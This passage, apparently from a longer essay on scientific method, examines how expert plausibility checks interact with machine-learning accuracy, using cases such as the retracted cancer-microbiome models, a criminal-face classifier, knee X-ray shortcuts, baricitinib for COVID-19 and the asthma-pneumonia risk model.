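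The weaker agents' errors show that knowledge of the literature can mislead as well as help. One problem asked about a black hole model in four dimensions, and a published paper had solved a similar one in five. Two agents, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's formulas without adapting them. Claude Opus 5.5 got another problem wrong when it could search the web, because it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those in the question. It did not make that mistake without the web. In both cases the work agreed with published physics but gave the wrong answer. *PHYRD* (2026) tests for this directly. Some of its problems change a condition in a published paper, and the solver has to check whether the paper's results still hold. Others require a sound derivation as well as a correct final formula. This catches lucky answers, but grading a derivation takes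 more judgement than comparing two numbers, and the experts can make errors in that judgement.

The agents scored almost as well without the web as with it, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that they have memorised much of the physics literature. Although the exact answers were not in print, an agent and an expert could both start from the same mistaken formula and reach the same wrong result. Nobody would notice the error, because people re-examine only the answers where the agent and the expert disagree. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers where they agree, working from first principles rather than from the shared formula.

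## Accurate models that specialists found to make no sense

People can easily miss an error that a model and an expert share, but a result that looks absurd gives them a reason to re-examine the data. Such results led people to re-examine the data behind a set of models that identified cancers from microbial DNA, and behind a network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces. Another team deliberately trained networks on an absurd task to see how well they would score.

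### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumours

Biologists have known for decades that some microbes cause cancer. Human papillomavirus causes cervical cancer, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause stomach cancer. In March 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the connection was much broader. They looked for microbial DNA and RNA in 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government database, and found a distinctive mix of microbes in 32 of 33 types of cancer. They trained models to tell each type from all the others, and most of the models were 95 to 100 percent accurate. For 20 types they also identified cancer from microbial DNA in patients' blood, which raised hopes of a blood test. Knight had co-founded a company to develop such tests, which had raised $17.5 million, according to The New York Times (2023).

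The team had adjusted the data for differences between the laboratories that processed the samples and had removed microbes that might have come from contamination. The models still scored well after the strictest version of this cleaning, which discarded up to 92.3 percent of the sequence data.

The high accuracy of some models was little evidence that they could detect a cancer. For example, only 79 samples came from patients with adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, so a model that never gave that diagnosis would have been right 99.6 percent of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, point out that after the strictest cleaning, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than a model with no information.

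The adrenal model was one that did beat this baseline. It found 96 percent of the adrenal cancers and correctly excluded 99.8 percent of the other samples. But its most important input, by a factor of almost ten, was *Hepandensovirus*, a group of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans. Several other models also relied most on organisms that have no known place in human disease:

| Cancer | Most important microbe | Where biologists know it from |
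|---|---|---|
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Eye (uveal melanoma) | *Thalassomonas* | Diseased coral |
| Cervix | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hot vents on the sea floor |

Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer called such organisms "a sure sign that something is going wrong". Two months later, in a reanalysis with a larger team, they wrote more cautiously that the odd organisms alone were "not a fatal flaw". The later judgement is better, because knowing which animals a shrimp virus infects doesn't show why it appeared in the results. It could have come from a dirty laboratory, a mislabelled database or a software error, and there was a small chance that it was a real discovery.

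### Human DNA and artificial tags

The reanalysis, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), found two errors, each enough to invalidate the original conclusions.

The first concerned how microbes were counted. A sequencing machine produces short stretches of genetic code, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore's team kept only the reads that had not matched the human genome and compared them with 59,974 microbial genomes. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues re-examined, this filtering had missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts that contained pieces of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so when a leftover human read matched one of these pieces, the software counted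 it as bacterial.

For one bladder tumour, the original data listed 327,985 reads from the bacterium *Streptococcus*, but the reanalysis found one. To confirm the cause, Gihawi and colleagues compared the same tumour's reads with a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, including draft genomes. The software labelled large numbers of reads as *Streptococcus*, and 98.1 percent of those reads matched human DNA.

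Specialists could not have found this error by looking for organisms that seemed out of place. *Streptococcus* commonly lives in people, so finding it in a tumour would surprise nobody, but its average count in the bladder samples was about 16,000 times too high.

The second error came from the adjustment for differences between laboratories, a step known as normalisation. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly where it went wrong, but they could compare the numbers before and after. For *Hepandensovirus*, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had a raw count of zero, and the remaining sample had a count of two. No model could learn to recognise a cancer from those counts. After normalisation, however, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancer samples had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A model could therefore do well with a single rule:

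if the value is 3.078874655 or less, answer "adrenocortical carcinoma".

(The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its counts fit only this direction.) The rule finds 71 of the 79 cancers, or 90 percent, and wrongly flags 77 of the other 17,546 samples, or 0.4 percent. Its AUC is about 0.95, although the virus was absent from every adrenal sample. The normalisation had in effect labelled the adrenal cancers, a form of data leakage that a random split would not reveal.

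Poore's team replied that the differences in the virus's values, about 0.006, were too small to matter. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer answered that any consistent difference, however small, is enough for the learning algorithms.

In the most convincing test, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero. They then ran the original team's code on the normalised values to recognise 32 types of cancer. The median model found 94 percent of the tumours of its type and correctly excluded 90 percent of the others. By a measure similar to AUC, 14 of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones. Since the raw data were the same for every tumour, the models' apparent skill must have come entirely from the normalisation.

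### The reply and the retraction

The original team defended its broader claim in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). According to Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, they wrote that new analyses with updated methods "validate our original conclusion" that different cancers have different microbial signatures. The editors of *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. They wrote that expert reviewers had examined the criticisms and the replies and confirmed that some of the conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. By then other papers had cited the study 610 times.

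More than a dozen studies had also reused its data, and some of them listed equally strange organisms. One model of breast cancer survival included *Methanothermus*, a microbe from hot vents in the deep sea. Published knowledge about these organisms gave reason to question the results, but the researchers and reviewers either didn't look it up or didn't think the problem was serious.

The retraction didn't settle whether cancers have distinctive microbes. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* compared later, corrected datasets from the two sides of the dispute. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the direction of the comparison, a cancer's microbes in one dataset resembled the same cancer's microbes in the other more than those of other cancers. The paper's conclusion that these microbial signatures are biological is too strong, because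 both datasets come from the Cancer Genome Atlas, where the type of cancer is closely linked to the centre that sequenced it. If one centre's equipment carried a particular bacterium, both datasets could show it as a signature of the cancers sequenced there.

*Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* calls the question unresolved where microbes are scarce, as they usually are in tumours. *The new microbiome on the block* points to decades of experimental evidence for microbes in at least a few types of tumour. The specialists were therefore right to distrust these models, but anyone who took the shrimp virus as evidence against the whole idea of microbes in tumours went too far.

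### A classifier of "criminal" faces

*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) defends a study that Durán uses as his standard example of "just a bunch of data analysis". Wu and Zhang had collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. Of these, 730 showed men the police had identified as criminals, and the other 1,126 came from the internet. They cropped the pictures to the face, evened out the brightness and trained four kinds of classifier. The best, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.9540. They announced a "law of normality", according to which the faces of non-criminals resemble one another more than those of criminals do.

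Durán misreads the AUC as accuracy, and so says the network classified about 95 percent of the faces correctly. The original paper reports an accuracy of 89.51 percent. Calling every man a non-criminal would have given an accuracy of 61 percent.

Wu and Zhang had tested the classifiers with tenfold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They then randomly assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" to the same photographs and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as proof that the original result came from a real difference between the two groups of faces.

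The test with random labels shows that the method doesn't find patterns where there are none, but not that the pattern it found had anything to do with crime. Suppose all the police photographs were slightly sharper than the others. With the true labels, sharpness would identify the criminals perfectly. After the labels were shuffled, sharper photographs would be no more likely than the others to be labelled criminal, so sharpness would predict nothing. A network that responded only to sharpness would therefore pass this test as well as one that had discovered something about criminals.

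Wu and Zhang considered that different cameras might leave traces. When they added enough random noise to hide such traces, the network's accuracy fell to 77 percent, still well above the baseline. The accuracy of three simpler classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes fell from 79–84 percent to 77–79 percent. These results make it unlikely that camera traces explain all of the classifiers' accuracy.

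But the positions of such points also depend on a person's expression. The police photographs were ordinary government portraits, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminals' photographs for their websites. On average, the non-criminals had a less curved upper lip and a wider angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and a faint smile could produce both differences. Wu and Zhang reply that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look, but admit that they did not control for such faint expressions. Even a more relaxed look would be enough for a model to use as a shortcut for telling the two groups apart.

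They also called it a "serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. They conceded that they had no information about the men's social and economic status, and said they expected accuracy to drop if they could control for it.

However, they rejected the charge that they had built a tool for the police, and calculated how badly it would work as one. They took 0.36 percent as the share of criminals in China, and assumed that the network flags 89 percent of criminals and 7 percent of everyone else. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

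0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.044.

About 96 percent of the men the network flagged would be innocent, even if it worked as well on the street as it did on the photographs.

### Where the photographs came from

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argue that trying to detect criminality from a face makes no sense. They imagine five photographs of the same person: before considering a crime, while planning one, after committing it, in prison and after release. Anyone training a classifier must decide which photographs to label "criminal", and every choice implies something science doesn't support. Changing the label at conviction, for example, implies that being convicted changes a person's face.

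This is a good argument against the idea that a face reveals a criminal nature, but it doesn't rule out a correlation between faces and convictions. Poverty, for instance, might affect both how a man looks and how likely a court is to convict him. A classifier could then do somewhat better than chance even if faces had no link to crime itself.

Their other, more damaging objection is that all the photographs of criminals came from the police and all the others from the internet, so any consistent difference between the two sources would separate the groups perfectly. Bowyer and colleagues found the same flaw in a later study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97 percent accuracy. Every "criminal" image in that study was a printed police photograph digitised with the same model of camera, while every "non-criminal" image was a direct photograph of a living person. Hashemi and Hall had noticed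 that the sources differed, but thought the effect negligible in most cases. According to one of them, they later agreed to retract the paper.

To demonstrate the problem, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 of these police photographs and 1,721 pictures from a public collection of faces. They trained a simple classifier on 60 percent of them, and it labelled 95.86 percent of the rest correctly. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. It labelled 63 percent of those people as criminals. The high score on held-out data had measured how well the classifier could distinguish the two collections of photographs.

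They did not reanalyse Wu and Zhang's photographs, which would have been difficult because the police had supplied 400 of the 730 criminal photographs under a confidentiality agreement. The demonstration therefore shows that a score like Wu and Zhang's can arise without any information about crime, but not that this happened in their study. The case against their claim rests on the study's design. The results fit the claim, but a difference between police portraits and website portraits would also be enough to explain the data.

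Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals should reject any such paper if the images for each label all come from a separate source. They say a better test could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or use pairs of faces cropped from the same group photograph.

Criminology gave people a reason to doubt the classifier, but finding the flaw took knowledge of cameras, image files and how people collect photographs. Criminology also hasn't always been a reliable guide. In the nineteenth century Cesare Lombroso founded a school which taught that criminals are born with distinctive features, and Hashemi and Hall cite him as an inspiration. A follower of that school would have thought the classifier fitted the theory very well.

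### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, trained one standard image-recognition network to predict from knee X-rays who avoided refried beans, and another to predict who avoided beer. They thought both tasks should be impossible (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients, which five clinical sites had collected for a study of osteoarthritis. The patients had also answered questions about their diet. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where 0.5 would be chance.

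These scores are much lower than those in the other two cases, but the researchers ruled out luck. The likely explanation is that an X-ray contains clues to where it was taken and who the patient was. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a related paper by the same team, reported that a network could identify which clinical centre an X-ray came from with over 95 percent accuracy, and that the patients differed considerably between centres.

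Even a modest difference between centres can produce such a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of patients avoid beer at one centre and 30 percent at another of the same size. A network that recognised only the centre, and gave all patients at the same centre the same score, would have an AUC of 0.65.

According to NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024), the networks relied on race, gender, the city and the model of X-ray machine. The researchers were more careful, explaining in a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* that a network's ability to learn such a variable "merely establishes potential", because it may not use the variable for another task. They also tried to remove the misleading information, for example by accounting for the site and the manufacturer of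 the machine. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, these attempts were only marginally successful because the networks picked up other patterns instead. They could even learn to tell the year of an X-ray. So the experiment identifies several possible shortcuts but doesn't show how much each contributed.

Some of the patterns may hold in other hospitals. If a knee X-ray gives clues to a person's sex, and men and women differ in how often they drink beer, a network could predict beer drinking there slightly better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Schilling told NHPR that nobody needs to know why a system flags a credit card payment as fraudulent before blocking the card. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude that drinking beer visibly changes the knee, however accurate the network's predictions were.

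The problem was obvious because the task was absurd. If Hill and colleagues had trained the same network to predict which patients' knees would get worse, a good score would have seemed reasonable. Yet Koback and colleagues found that patients' outcomes also differed between centres, so the network could have used the same shortcut. An orthopaedic surgeon who checked only whether the prediction made sense would have approved it.

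### Suspicion and proof

In the cancer case, biologists' knowledge of the organisms gave them a reason to check the data, and the reanalysis then showed what was wrong. If Poore's team had responded to the criticism by deleting every microbe that seemed out of place, the lists would have looked sensible, but the inflated counts of *Streptococcus* and the labels that normalisation had attached to other microbes would have remained. Specialists would then have had less reason to look further. Removing implausible inputs is therefore a poor remedy unless someone first finds out how they got there.

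A plausible input doesn't make a model accurate, either. The liver cancer model was no more accurate overall than a model with no information, and only 40 percent of the samples it labelled as liver cancer were liver cancer. Yet judged by its most important microbe, it was among the most sensible of all the models, because that microbe was *Orthohepadnavirus*, the group that includes the hepatitis B virus, a known cause of liver cancer.

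Reanalysis also requires access to the data. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer praised Poore's team for publishing its data and code, which allowed outsiders to find errors that the team had missed. Nobody could do the same with confidential police photographs. When a model's makers can't share their data, specialists' doubts about the model may stay unresolved for years, even if the doubts are mistaken.

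### The cases that nobody writes up

These examples can't show that an accurate model is usually wrong if specialists find it absurd, because they are famous for being wrong, and Hill and colleagues designed theirs to make no sense. A sound model that specialists dismissed would probably remain unknown. Its makers might abandon it or never publish it, and nobody would reanalyse the data to show that the specialists were mistaken. Ratti and Zuchowski similarly observe that unsuccessful research strategies are hard to find in print, because scientists usually move on without documenting them in detail.

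Suppose specialists reject 100 high-scoring models as implausible, of which 60 are flawed and 40 are sound. Other researchers pick 20 of them at random, reanalyse the data, and find 12 flawed and 8 sound. Showing that a model is flawed makes a more interesting paper than confirming that it is sound, so they publish their findings on all 12 flawed models but only one of the 8 sound ones. A reader would find that the specialists were right in 12 of the 13 published cases, or 92 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent.

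Sound models are more likely to be accepted when events quickly test their predictions, as the hurricane season did for DeepMind's weather model. There is no such quick test for a model reported to find microbes in tumours.

Flawed models that look sensible are missing from the record too, because nobody has a reason to recheck their data. To judge how much a failed check should lower trust in a model, researchers need to know how often sound models fail it as well as how often flawed ones do. A collection of exposed failures gives neither figure. A better study would start with high-scoring models chosen before anyone judged whether they made sense. Specialists would then rate each one as plausible or implausible, and a separate team would reanalyse the data behind all of them without seeing the ratings.

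## Results that fitted accepted knowledge, and results that did not

Specialists' judgements are easier to assess when published before anyone knows the outcome. That happened with baricitinib, an arthritis drug that researchers identified as a possible COVID-19 treatment using BenevolentAI's knowledge graph. Its supporters explained in February 2020 why it should help, rheumatologists explained in April why it might do harm, and large randomised trials followed. Readers can therefore compare each side's reasons with the results. However, people remember the case because the drug worked, so it isn't good evidence of how often such proposals succeed.

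### Two reasons to expect a benefit

Many viruses enter a cell by endocytosis. The virus attaches to a protein on the cell's surface, and the cell folds its membrane around the virus and draws it in. The proteins AAK1 and GAK help to regulate this process. In *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*, Richardson, Griffin and colleagues (2020) searched the graph for approved drugs that might interrupt endocytosis. The graph contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors, of which 47 were approved for medical use and six inhibited AAK1 strongly. The team thought some of the six were unsafe for large numbers of sick people because they were cancer drugs with serious side effects.

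Three weeks later, Stebbing, Phelan and colleagues (2020) argued in *COVID-19* that baricitinib could also treat the inflammation that damages the lungs in severe cases. The drug reduces inflammation by blocking JAK1 and JAK2. Two similar drugs, ruxolitinib and fedratinib, also block these proteins, but patients could not tolerate the doses needed to inhibit AAK1 as well. A third, tofacitinib, had no detectable effect on AAK1. Baricitinib therefore seemed to be the only one of the four that could both reduce inflammation and inhibit AAK1.

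*The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* describes scientists reaching this conclusion by going back and forth between the graph and their own expertise. The drug's later success is therefore evidence about the scientists and the software together.

The figures that Stebbing and colleagues published suggest that the antiviral half of the argument was weaker. They estimated that 34 nanomoles per litre (nM) of baricitinib would halve AAK1's activity inside a cell, and that the free drug in the blood would peak at 103 nM. But that peak was for a dose of 10 milligrams a day, and the trials used 4. If the level rises in proportion to the dose, the peak would be about 41 nM. A standard approximation is

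share inhibited = C / (C + C₅₀),

where C is the drug's concentration and C₅₀ the concentration that halves the protein's activity. At 4 milligrams, baricitinib would then inhibit 55 percent of AAK1's activity at the peak and 24 percent just before the next daily dose. For GAK, with a C₅₀ of 272 nM, the peak figure is only 13 percent. For JAK1, with a C₅₀ of 12 nM, the figures are 77 and 48 percent. In a later laboratory test, *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients*, baricitinib bound AAK1 about twice as tightly as the first estimate, which would raise the peak figure for AAK1 to about 70 percent. So the drug really does bind the protein, but at the dose patients received it probably blocked inflammation more fully than viral entry.

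### The objection and the reply

Some clinicians were sceptical from the start. They thought a drug used to suppress the immune system was an unlikely choice for a severe infection, the medical news site the limbic reported. In *Baricitinib for COVID-19*, Favalli, Biggioggero and colleagues (2020) then suggested that baricitinib might help the coronavirus to multiply, because it weakens the interferon response to viruses. In earlier arthritis trials, shingles had occurred at a rate of 4.2 cases per 100 patients per year on baricitinib, against 1.0 on placebo. Favalli and colleagues advised "extreme caution" in susceptible patients.

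Stebbing and colleagues had already argued that side effects would be trivial over a course of one or two weeks. The shingles figures support this. An extra 3.2 cases per 100 patients per year is about one extra case per 800 patients over 14 days, if hospital patients have the same risk as arthritis patients. But a low risk of shingles doesn't rule out the more serious possibility that the drug would make COVID-19 itself worse.

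After the trials, Richardson and Stebbing (2022), in *Baricitinib as the treatment of choice for hospitalised individuals with COVID-19*, suggested an answer based on timing. They say the drug helped most when patients were close to needing intensive care, by which time the interferon response is probably fading. They also mention a proposal that blocking interferon could be useful, because interferon seemed to make cells produce more ACE2, the surface protein to which the virus attaches. Later data suggested that the extra ACE2 was an inactive form, so this further reason to expect a benefit, based on the same signalling pathway, was probably mistaken.

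### What the trials found

The early clinical reports were extremely favourable. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* lists studies without random assignment in which patients on the drug had 40 to 60 percent fewer deaths, and in one case 95 percent fewer. Three large randomised trials found smaller effects:

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Deaths within 28 days | Ratio of death rates (95% interval) |
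|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Baricitinib or placebo, with the antiviral drug remdesivir | 5.1% against 7.8% | 0.65 (0.39–1.09) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Baricitinib or placebo, with usual care | 8.1% against 13.1% | 0.57 (0.41–0.78) |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care with or without baricitinib | 12.4% against 13.6% | 0.87 (0.77–0.99) |

A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with baricitinib. ACTT-2 mainly tested recovery time, which fell from a median of eight days to seven. Its interval for deaths includes 1, so its result on deaths was inconclusive. COV-BARRIER found no clear effect on its main outcome, which was dying or needing more help with breathing. This happened to 27.8 percent of patients on baricitinib and 30.5 percent on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The large fall in deaths in that trial was a secondary result and needed confirmation.

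RECOVERY, a British trial, found that baricitinib reduced deaths among patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19, though by much less than earlier trials had suggested. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2022), in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, combined its result with those of eight earlier trials of drugs that block JAK proteins. The earlier trials alone had suggested 43 percent fewer deaths, and adding RECOVERY lowered the estimate to 20 percent. Doctors and patients in RECOVERY knew who was taking baricitinib, but that could hardly affect the count of deaths.

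The trials also answer part of Favalli and colleagues' objection. In ACTT-2, 5.9 percent of patients on baricitinib developed a new infection, compared with 11.2 percent on placebo, and RECOVERY found no significant excess of other infections. But the objection may still be right for the people it most concerned. RECOVERY excluded people with active tuberculosis or very few infection-fighting white blood cells, fewer than 1 percent of its patients had HIV, and doctors could leave out anyone they thought clearly unsuitable for the drug.

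### Which half of the mechanism worked

The trials support the anti-inflammatory half of the proposal much better than the antiviral half. RECOVERY didn't measure the virus, so it can't separate the two directly, but comparing baricitinib with similar drugs gives some indication. If blocking AAK1 saved lives, baricitinib should do better than ruxolitinib and tofacitinib, which reduce inflammation but should have little or no effect on viral entry at normal doses. RECOVERY's meta-analysis includes five trials of those two drugs. Pooling their figures by the same method gives a ratio of 0.50 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.83), compared with 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) for the baricitinib trials.

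This comparison shows no sign that baricitinib's extra mechanism made it more effective, but it is a weak comparison because 126 of the 153 deaths in the other five trials occurred in a single trial, and the patients were different kinds of people. Animal evidence points the same way, however. According to *Drug vignettes*, a review from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, viral RNA persisted in infected macaques whether or not they received baricitinib, but the treated animals had less inflammation and lung damage.

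The timing of treatment is less informative. A drug that blocks viral entry should work best early, and half the patients in RECOVERY had been ill for at least nine days. In ACTT-2 the benefit was greatest in patients on high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, whose median recovery time was 10 days with the drug and 18 without it. Patients who needed no oxygen did not clearly benefit. This pattern agrees with Richardson and Stebbing's account, but in RECOVERY, which was much larger, the effect on deaths did not differ significantly by how much breathing support patients had or by whether they had been ill for more than a week.

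*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review, calls baricitinib one of the clearest examples of an AI-assisted proposal that was later validated both mechanistically and clinically. The review is right about the clinical validation, but the mechanism was only partly validated. Laboratories confirmed that the drug binds AAK1, but nobody has shown that this binding helped patients. The AAK1 link was also the more original part of the proposal, since doctors already knew that baricitinib reduces inflammation.

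### Whether the fit or the trials justified belief

Durán asks whether Richardson's team was justified in believing that baricitinib was a medically valid answer. In February 2020 the team proposed only a trial, and an example in their letter shows why they couldn't conclude more. Molecular modelling had suggested that another treatment, the HIV drugs lopinavir and ritonavir, was likely to be effective, but the RECOVERY trial tested the combination in 2020 and found no reduction in deaths.

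A rough calculation shows how much more the trials contributed than the mechanism. If a drug has a 10 percent chance of reducing deaths, a good mechanism raises this to 13 percent, using the invented but plausible rates given earlier for mechanisms in drug development. The combined results of the four baricitinib trials in the meta-analysis are about 800 times as probable if the drug cuts deaths by a fifth as if it has no effect. They raise the chance to about 99 percent, whether it starts at 13 percent or 10 percent. The calculation overstates the certainty, because it treats the effect as the same in every trial, and RECOVERY's result differed from the earlier ones by more than chance would usually explain. But the trials contributed so much more than the mechanism that this hardly affects the comparison.

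The drug got tested because the proposal fitted established knowledge. Hospitals could try only a few of the thousands of approved drugs, and ACTT-2 enrolled its first patient three months after the letter appeared. The thought experiment about BenevolentAI's twin leaves out this practical advantage. An equally correct proposal from unexplained data analysis might have waited much longer for a trial.

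### Sex from the eye and race from X-rays

In 2018, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues reported in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* that a neural network could tell whether a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, belonged to a man or a woman, which eye doctors could not do. The network had an AUC of 0.97 on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Specialists would not have been able to explain the result from what they knew about eyes.

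UK Biobank had also supplied some of the training data, so this was not a test on data from a new source. Korot and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 with a different network. It still worked on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, but its accuracy was 79 percent, compared with about 87 percent on UK Biobank photographs.

Delavari and colleagues went on to look for the cause in a 2023 paper. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas, based on pictures of what a network responded to. Nine appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in a third. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level and now did much better. Because the researchers tested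 their ideas on new photographs, their explanation is much stronger than one that specialists make up after seeing a list of important inputs. The five differences may not account for all of the network's accuracy.

The ability of networks to predict race from medical images was harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, and the networks also did well on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from such images. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases gave 0.61. The networks could even predict race from images so heavily filtered that people could hardly recognise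 them as X-rays.

Part of the explanation seems to lie in how the X-rays are taken and processed. In 2024 William Lotter showed, with two large collections of chest X-rays, that these steps affect a network's predictions of race. For example, the X-rays may pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, often depending on how ill the patient is and where in the hospital the X-ray is taken. If these circumstances differ between racial groups, the direction is a clue to the patient's race. Lotter did not find that such factors fully explained the predictions.

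Both results were true in that the networks recovered what patients had reported. People could accept this without an explanation because the answers were on record and the networks also worked elsewhere. In the X-ray studies, the same hospitals supplied images of patients from every racial group, whereas the police had supplied one group of photographs in the study of supposed criminal faces and websites had supplied the other. Even so, a high AUC for race is not evidence of a biological difference between races, and the network's accuracy could change if a hospital changed its imaging routine.

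### Asthma and pneumonia

A real pattern that holds in every hospital can still lead to a deadly decision. In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

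Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. The rule that linked asthma to a lower risk of death therefore described the records correctly. The researchers decided against using the neural networks because these had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps similar ones that nobody could see.

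The model had estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), the probability that an asthmatic patient dies when given the usual treatment. Doctors deciding whom to send home needed P(death | asthma, sent home). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 200 would die at home. A model that predicts a 5 percent risk for them will do well on held-out data, because the held-out patients also received intensive care. A model that predicts 20 percent would be safer but would score worse on the same data. If a hospital used the 5 percent model and sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 6 percent, 150 more of every 1,000 asthmatic patients would die.

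Neither more test data nor data from another hospital with the same policy would reveal this danger, because the harm begins only when doctors act on the predictions and change the treatment. A trial comparing patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't could detect it, but some of the patients might die in the process. Checking the model against established knowledge revealed the danger without putting patients at risk.

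The check against medical knowledge worked because doctors could read the rule. A doctor who saw only the neural network's risk estimates would have noticed nothing obviously wrong. Caruana and colleagues therefore applied a more modern method to records of 14,199 patients. It adds up separate contributions from each input and from some pairs of inputs, so doctors can inspect each contribution on a graph. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of a random forest, a common and much less readable method. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Doctors could correct that contribution by hand without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training would have been a worse remedy, because the model could have learned part of the same pattern from other inputs that go with asthma, such as wheezing.

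### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Setting the statistical result against the knowledge check gives four combinations, and what a scientist should do next is different in each:

| | Fits accepted knowledge | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong statistical result | Baricitinib after the trials. Use it for patients like those tested, and find out which mechanism matters. | Sex from retinas and race from X-rays (true), asthma and pneumonia (true but misleading), microbes in tumours (unfounded). Recheck the data before acting. |
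| Weak or missing statistical result | Baricitinib in February 2020 (untested), lopinavir and ritonavir (tested, no benefit). Run a large enough test, and accept the answer. | The orbit network's formulas for gravity. Drop the result unless a test is cheap or the stakes are high. |

Results in the upper right cell are the hardest to judge, because discoveries, traps and errors look alike there. The quickest check is to compare the raw data with the processed data, which was enough to expose the shrimp virus in the tumour samples as an error. If the data are sound, the next step is a test on new data in which every source supplies cases of every kind. A result that passes both checks is probably a real pattern, as with sex and the retina. Acting on a prediction can still change the conditions that made it true, as in the asthma case, so somebody who knows how the data arose should consider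 this risk before anyone uses the prediction. Finding the cause of the pattern can take years, but a user who only needs the prediction may not have to wait for it.

When a result fits accepted knowledge but the statistics are weak, the size of the test matters. ACTT-2 recorded only 61 deaths, too few to tell a useful drug from a useless one, so its unclear result on deaths was no reason to give up on baricitinib. RECOVERY recorded 1,060 deaths. If a trial of that size finds no benefit, a plausible mechanism is a poor reason to keep giving patients the drug, though scientists may want to know which step in the mechanism failed.

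A result that does not fit established knowledge and also has a weak score usually deserves no more work. In a field where little is known, however, the lack of fit counts less against the result, and the weak score may only mean that there was little data.
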